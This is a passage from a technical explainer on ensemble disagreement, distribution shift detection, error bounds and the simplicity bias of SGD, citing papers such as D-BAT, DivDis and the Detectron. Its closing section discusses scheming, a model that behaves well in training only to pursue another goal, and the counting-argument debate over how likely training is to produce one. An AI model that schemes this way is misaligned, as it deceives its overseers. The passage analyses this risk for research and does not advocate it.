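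The distance is close to 0 if the texts have many patterns in common and close to 1 if they have few. Two texts can also seem similar just because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled each text's bytes, measured the distances again and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances didn't predict.

Pairs with more distant text shared fewer failures. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks, so the method predicts shared failure poorly for any one pair. Without the controls, excess shared failure fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the closest text to 0.086 among the most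 distant, which still failed together more than the baseline predicts.

The study is observational and covers only pairs of models. It doesn't show that choosing models that write less alike makes a group of them more reliable, or identify what makes two models alike. Two models may write similarly because they share training text, or because one developer trained its model on another model's output.

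### Telling the sources of agreement apart

To find out why models agree, researchers have to change one possible cause and hold the others fixed. Most experiments so far do this for only one or two causes.

| Possible source of agreement | Informative experiment | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Keep the data and architecture, and randomize the head or all the weights | Fine-tuned copies with one starting head often stayed near the diagonal, and random heads usually moved agreement toward the accuracy line |
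| Task data | Break a suspected link in the training data, such as the one between sea and ships | Salaudeen's vision-language models, which had no training on the task data, didn't show the negative trends of models that had |
| Pretraining data | Pretrain one architecture on different collections of text, then compare wrong answers | Mayilvahanan's experiments changed the text and found large effects on losses, but did not compare wrong answers |
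| Architecture | Train different architectures on identical data | Graph networks agreed between labeled nodes where ordinary networks did not |
| Answer key | Ask experts to recheck questions on which unrelated models choose the same "wrong" option | The leaderboard comparisons take the key as correct |

Training networks on separate random samples is a poor way to test whether the task data causes their shared mistakes. Two samples of CIFAR-10 photographs both show ships on the sea, so networks trained on them can both learn to use water as a sign of a ship, even if the samples share no photographs. To find out whether the data itself is misleading, researchers have to add photographs of planes on water, or remove the water from some of the ship photographs, and check whether the networks still agree.

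Commercial language models differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate why they share mistakes. Models from two companies may differ in architecture and fine-tuning but learn from much of the same web text. On open leaderboards, models with the same architecture are often fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, so Kim's figure of 0.076 for a common architecture may partly reflect shared weights and data. Goel and colleagues report that alternative architectures such as Mamba may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse. That makes architecture a less likely explanation for the similarity, but pretraining data, instruction tuning and the questions themselves remain possible causes.

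## Random training runs compared with networks trained to disagree

Networks that differ only in their seed show which predictions one training procedure tends to produce. Other networks may fit the same data equally well and make different predictions, but adding seeds won't reveal them if the procedure almost never produces them. For instance, in the two-weight model from the first section, runs that start close to zero never reach the weights 1 and 0, which also fit the data perfectly. To find such alternatives, researchers train networks to fit the training labels while disagreeing with one another on unlabeled inputs.

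Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, compared an ordinary ensemble of two networks with a pair trained to disagree. They altered Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, so that in training every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. The test photographs also included mismatched birds, and the researchers measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. The ordinary ensemble scored 34.8%. Labeling a few test photographs to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so neither network had learned a rule that worked well on every combination. When the two networks were trained to disagree, the same selection step gave 82.4%.

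### Two features that predict the label equally well

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train their networks one after another, a method they call D-BAT. The first network trains normally. The second minimizes

loss on the training labels + α × agreement penalty on the unlabeled inputs,

where α sets how much disagreement matters. If the two networks give class 1 probabilities p and p′, the penalty for one input is

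−log[p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′].

The expression in brackets is the chance that two labels differ if we draw one from each network's probabilities. If the first network gives class 1 a probability of 99%, the second network's penalty is 3.92 when it also gives 99%, 0.69 when it gives 50% and 0.02 when it gives 1%. With more than two classes, the method compares one network's predicted class with all the other classes combined.

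A small case shows what this objective finds. Suppose every training object is either red and square, with label 1, or blue and round, with label 0. The training labels don't determine the answers for a red round object or a blue square one, so four rules fit:

| Rule for label 1 | Red and round | Blue and square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Square | 0 | 1 |
| Red or square | 1 | 1 |
| Red and square | 0 | 0 |

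If the first network has learned the color rule, only the shape rule contradicts it on both open inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the D-BAT objective then leads to the shape rule, as long as the unlabeled data include both mixed combinations.

Networks trained on images tend to rely on whichever feature is easier to learn. In the first three rows below, the training data had an easy feature, such as the color of a digit, that predicted the label perfectly but was useless in the test. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary training, then with D-BAT.

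| Task | Unlabeled data from the test source | Unlabeled data from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Coat or dress, next to a digit | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
| Car or truck, next to a digit | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | 80.3% → 93.1% | 80.3% → 88.8% |
| Waterbirds, original version | 86.0% → 88.7% | not reported |
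| Office-Home, everyday objects in several styles | 50.4% → 51.1% | 51.7% → 51.7% |

The second test with colored digits used five digits instead of ten, which makes guessing easier. The ordinary networks did little better than guessing on the three artificial tasks, so they had learned almost nothing about the harder feature. On the natural datasets, D-BAT helped a great deal on Camelyon17 and hardly at all on Office-Home. These accuracies are for the better of the two networks, so they show that a better rule fitted the training labels, but not that anyone could have known in advance which network had learned it.

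D-BAT needs unlabeled inputs that break the link between the two features, and even then it can fail. If the unlabeled images look obviously different from the training images, the second network can keep the color rule and simply reverse its answers on those images. It then disagrees with the first network on the unlabeled images without having learned anything about shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

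### Independent answers instead of opposite ones

The method of Lee and colleagues, DivDis, uses an objective that doesn't reward such reversals. It attaches several heads to one network and trains them all on the labels. For every pair of heads, it also minimizes the *mutual information* between their answers on the unlabeled data:

Σ P(a, b) log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is how often the first head answers a while the second answers b. The sum is zero when knowing one head's answer tells us nothing about the other's.

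Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabeled ones show all four combinations equally often. If two heads each label half the unlabeled photographs "cow", their mutual information is log 2, or 0.69, when they always give the same answer and also when they always give opposite answers. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, their answers are independent and the mutual information is zero.

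A head that gave every unlabeled photograph the same label would also bring the mutual information to zero. To prevent this, the objective includes a third term that keeps each head's label frequencies close to an assumed distribution, such as the one in the training data.

The labels alone can't identify the right head, so DivDis then uses a few more. It selects the unlabeled inputs on which the heads differ most, a person labels them, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example above, one labeled photograph of a cow on sand could be enough to identify the right head. On the altered Waterbirds data, DivDis with four such labels did better than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels.

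DivDis had mixed results on ordinary benchmarks. It reached 90.4% accuracy on Camelyon17, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabeled data. On CelebA's hardest group, it reached 55.0% whether the researchers tuned it with group labels or on average accuracy, which doesn't require those labels. A rival method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy.

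### Disagreeing on hard training examples

It is often unclear what the unlabeled data should be. For a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, no one has a list of the misleading correlations or a collection of photographs that breaks them. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, therefore use the training photographs themselves. They apply D-BAT's penalty to every training example and weight it by

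α = ensemble's loss on the example / (average loss in the batch)².

Each example's weight is its loss divided by the square of the average loss. When the average loss is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.4. Squaring the average keeps the weights small early in training, when losses are high everywhere and a high loss doesn't yet show that an example is hard. To save computation, the method compares one random pair of networks per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained model.

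Averaging the outputs of five such networks gave 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R's paintings and cartoons, and averaging 50 gave 53.8%, compared with 44.7% for a single ordinary network. To detect unfamiliar inputs, the researchers take the highest probability any member gives to each class and add these up. The total is 1 if all members output the same probabilities and 5 if five members are each certain of a different class.

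The best version detected photographs of unknown species with an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.969 for the best ordinary ensemble. Its members gave an average of 4.68 different answers per unfamiliar photograph and 1.36 per familiar one. Its accuracy on familiar photographs was 82.9%, about 2.5 percentage points below the ordinary ensemble's.

In the version that best detected corrupted photographs, the five members gave five different answers to virtually every familiar photograph, and the ensemble labeled 1.0% of them correctly. Training examples have to fix the answers on familiar inputs, but here the penalty outweighed the examples. That ensemble may be useful for detecting corrupted photographs, but its disagreement doesn't show what the training data leave open, because its members no longer fit the data.

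### Detecting harmful shift by trying to disagree

If the training data firmly determine the answers on a new batch, it should be hard to train a network that fits those data and contradicts the deployed network on the batch. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a test on this idea, which they call the Detectron:

1. Train a new classifier on the original labels and, with a small weight, train it to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new batch.
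2. Set aside the inputs on which it disagrees and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Stop after five classifiers at most.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 familiar batches of the same size, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than 95% of theirs.

For a batch of N inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so disagreeing on all ten inputs in a batch of ten counts for 10/11, less than predicting one more training label correctly. With more than two classes, the loss pushes the new classifier to spread its probability evenly over every label except the deployed classifier's.

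Step 4 is essential because a flexible network can eventually learn to disagree on any input. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained the classifiers for too long, they disagreed on nearly all inputs, so their disagreement rate no longer separated shifted data from familiar data. The test therefore measures how much more easily classifiers learn to disagree on the new batch than on familiar data.

They also prove a result for a simpler version, which measures disagreement on inputs the new classifier didn't train on. Draw n inputs from each source and count the disagreements. If the sources are the same, each count is equally likely to be the larger one, so the new source has the larger count with probability ½(1 − chance of a tie). Ties are rarest when the classifiers disagree half the time, which gives an upper limit of

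½[1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ],

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 the limit is 41%, so a true probability above that implies a shift. The practical test doesn't hold inputs back, because splitting a batch of ten would leave too few. It relies on the familiar batches for its false-alarm rate instead.

The table shows how often each method detected a shift, with false alarms held at 5%.

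| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 | Heart disease records, 10 | Heart disease records, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% | 2% | 32% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% | 13% | 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

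The difference between random training runs and networks trained to disagree is clearest on Camelyon17. Even with 50 tissue patches, the test based on disagreement among ordinary networks had a detection rate barely above the false-alarm rate, while the Detectron needed only ten patches to detect the shift. Networks trained to fit the old hospitals' labels could be made to contradict the deployed network much more easily on the new hospital's patches than on patches from the old hospitals. On CIFAR-10.1 with ten inputs, the Detectron's lead over ensemble entropy is within the margin of error. The heart disease results aren't directly comparable, because the Detectron used decision trees and the ensembles used small neural networks.

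The Detectron assumes that the inputs have changed but the correct label for any given input has not, so it can't detect a change in the labels themselves. The result also depends on the class of models. The test can't find an alternative rule that the class can't represent, and Ginsberg and colleagues warn that an unsuitable class can hide harmful shifts. All three benchmarks in the table involve shifts that lower accuracy, so they don't show how often the test would flag a harmless shift.

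### A bound on error from the strongest critic

The Detectron gives a yes-or-no answer. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar search to limit how large the error could be. For a deployed network h and any other classifier h′, they define the *disagreement discrepancy* as

Δ(h, h′) = OOD disagreement of h and h′ − ID disagreement of h and h′.

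If h′ were the true labeling rule, disagreement with it would be error. It follows directly that

OOD error of h = ID error of h + Δ(h, true rule).

No one can compute the last term without OOD labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a *critic*, a classifier that agrees with h on familiar inputs and disagrees with it on the new ones as much as possible. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling of inputs, it follows that

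OOD error ≤ measured ID error + critic's measured Δ + √[(n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm)],

where n and m are the numbers of ID and OOD inputs.

For example, suppose h has an ID error of 5%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 2% of ID inputs and 30% of OOD inputs. The first two terms add up to 33%. With 10,000 inputs from each source and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 points. Some test sets in the experiments had as few as 68 inputs, and for those the last term adds almost 19 points.

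In the earlier example, a network has learned the grass rule for cows, but either the grass rule or the shape rule could be correct. Any single estimate of the network's error is badly off in at least one of these cases, while an upper bound of 50% is valid in both. A critic that learns the shape rule would produce this bound. The critic doesn't have to find the correct rule, as long as the rule it finds differs from h at least as much as the correct rule does.

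The assumption is plausible because the true labels aren't chosen to contradict a particular network, whereas the critic is trained to do so. But the critic is only a linear classifier on h's features or output scores. Without this restriction the bound would be useless, since the critic could contradict h on every new input. The restriction also means that the true rule might differ from h in ways no such critic can match. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The theorem adds an intuitive condition that users can judge and a way to predict where the bound will fail.

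They predicted one such failure. Some training methods adjust a network's features until familiar and new inputs look alike. A critic with a large discrepancy Δ would let us tell them apart. If we guessed that an input is new whenever the critic disagrees with h, we would be right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, given equal numbers of each kind. Features that hide the difference between familiar and new inputs therefore force Δ to be small, whether or not h is accurate.

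The experiments covered 11 image datasets and several training methods. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error. The first two columns of results leave out the feature-matching methods.

| Method | Average distance from the true error | Coverage | Coverage with feature-matching methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
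| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Bound, critic uses all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Bound, critic uses output scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

ATC was closer on average but too optimistic 70% of the time. The bound based on output scores was almost always valid, but it differed from the true error by 15 points on average. That bound might suit a hospital deciding whether a network is safe to use, but it is too loose for choosing between two good networks. The comparison doesn't include ALine.

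### What ordinary training favors

A network found by one of these searches proves that the training labels allow its answers, but ordinary training might never produce those answers. How likely it is to do so depends on which of the networks that fit the labels it tends to produce.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether this preference comes from gradient descent or was already present in the network's architecture. They treated two networks as the same *function* if they labeled every image in a test set identically, and considered only functions that fit all the training labels. For each function f they compared two probabilities:

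- the probability that a run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, ends at f;
- the probability of getting f by drawing all the weights at random and keeping only draws that fit the training labels.

The researchers estimated the probability that training produces each function by training between 10,000 and a million networks per setting and counting how often each function appeared. They couldn't do the same for networks with randomly drawn weights, because almost none would fit the labels. Instead, they used a Gaussian process, which matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

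The two probabilities were strongly correlated across several architectures, datasets and versions of SGD. Under random sampling, the probabilities of functions that fit the training data differed by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny group of simple functions with low test error had most of the total probability. SGD also mostly found functions from this group. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalize mainly because far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that the biases of SGD are secondary. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported a similar match for two versions of SGD on small logical functions, and possible signs that SGD sometimes departs from random sampling.

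The experiments used two-class tasks and fairly wide networks, and the random-sampling probabilities are approximations. Mingard and colleagues found that the optimizer and batch size had small but measurable effects, and they cite another group that found larger differences when it sampled networks of finite width. They compared how networks label test images from the same datasets as the training images, so the results don't show which rule a network learns when the possible rules differ only after a shift.

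*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* measures how much results vary between training runs. On CIFAR-10, random seeds that score above average on one set of photographs don't keep that advantage on new ones, because trained networks make nearly independent errors. Whether a run labels one photograph correctly hardly affects its chances on another. Of 60,000 runs, 36.2% labeled one photograph correctly and 60.7% labeled another correctly. If these events were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

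If a share εᵢ of runs gets photograph i wrong and errors are independent, the variance of test accuracy over n photographs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For networks trained for 64 passes through the data, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Most of that variation is noise from testing on only 10,000 photographs. The variance of true accuracy, meaning accuracy on unlimited data from the same source, was about 20 times smaller, giving a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

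Training runs with about the same accuracy can still get different photographs right. Two runs differ in whether they get photograph i right with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), and the predicted standard deviation implies that they differ on about 4.2% of photographs. These differences go in both directions and nearly cancel, so all runs are about equally accurate.

Differences between runs stop canceling out under a distribution shift. The paper reports that runs then differ substantially in their true accuracy on the shifted data, so one run can be consistently more accurate than another. True accuracy also varies between runs when networks are trained too briefly. After only four passes through the training data, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.56 percentage points, compared with the 0.22 expected if errors were independent. The data and training procedure thus fix a network's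 average accuracy much more tightly on familiar inputs than on shifted ones.

### Does counting functions predict what training yields?

The red and square objects show why it matters what we count. Suppose a linear classifier gives each object the score w₁c + w₂s + b, where c is 1 for red and −1 for blue, s is 1 for square and −1 for round, and a positive score means label 1. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b from a standard normal distribution and keep the draws that fit the training labels, the four rules are not equally common. Gradient descent from the same random starting points gives a third set of frequencies:

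| Rule for label 1 | Each rule counted once | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| Square | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| Red or square | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| Red and square | 25% | 14% | 0% |

Gradient descent brings b to zero and w₁ + w₂ to 1 but never changes w₁ − w₂, so the classifier learns the color rule if w₁ started larger than w₂ and the shape rule otherwise. (Image networks don't split evenly like this, because color is easier for them to learn.) Two distributions can therefore give negligible probability to the same functions and still differ by a noticeable factor on the most probable ones. A correlation over hundreds of orders of magnitude wouldn't reveal a difference of that size.

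The same distinction matters in a dispute about AI safety. Some researchers worry about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. They argue that training is more likely to produce a schemer because many goals would give a model a reason to act this way, while few would make it behave well for the intended reason. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that, among functions that fit a training set, those that fail on new data vastly outnumber those that generalize. By the same reasoning, trained networks should always fail on new data, but they usually generalize.

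Critics replied that this refutes only one way of counting. They argued that each function should count in proportion to the number of parameter settings, or programs, that produce it. This weighting correctly favors functions that generalize, and a counting argument about goals could still hold under it.

Mingard's results support part of each position. Counting every function once is a very poor guide to training, as Belrose and Pope maintain. Weighting each function by how often randomly drawn weights produce it came close to matching training in the settings tested, as their critics would expect. But the functions in those experiments were two-class labelings of small test sets. Applying the argument to scheming would require estimating how much of a large model's weight space leads to scheming and how much to the intended behavior, and then showing that training follows those proportions.
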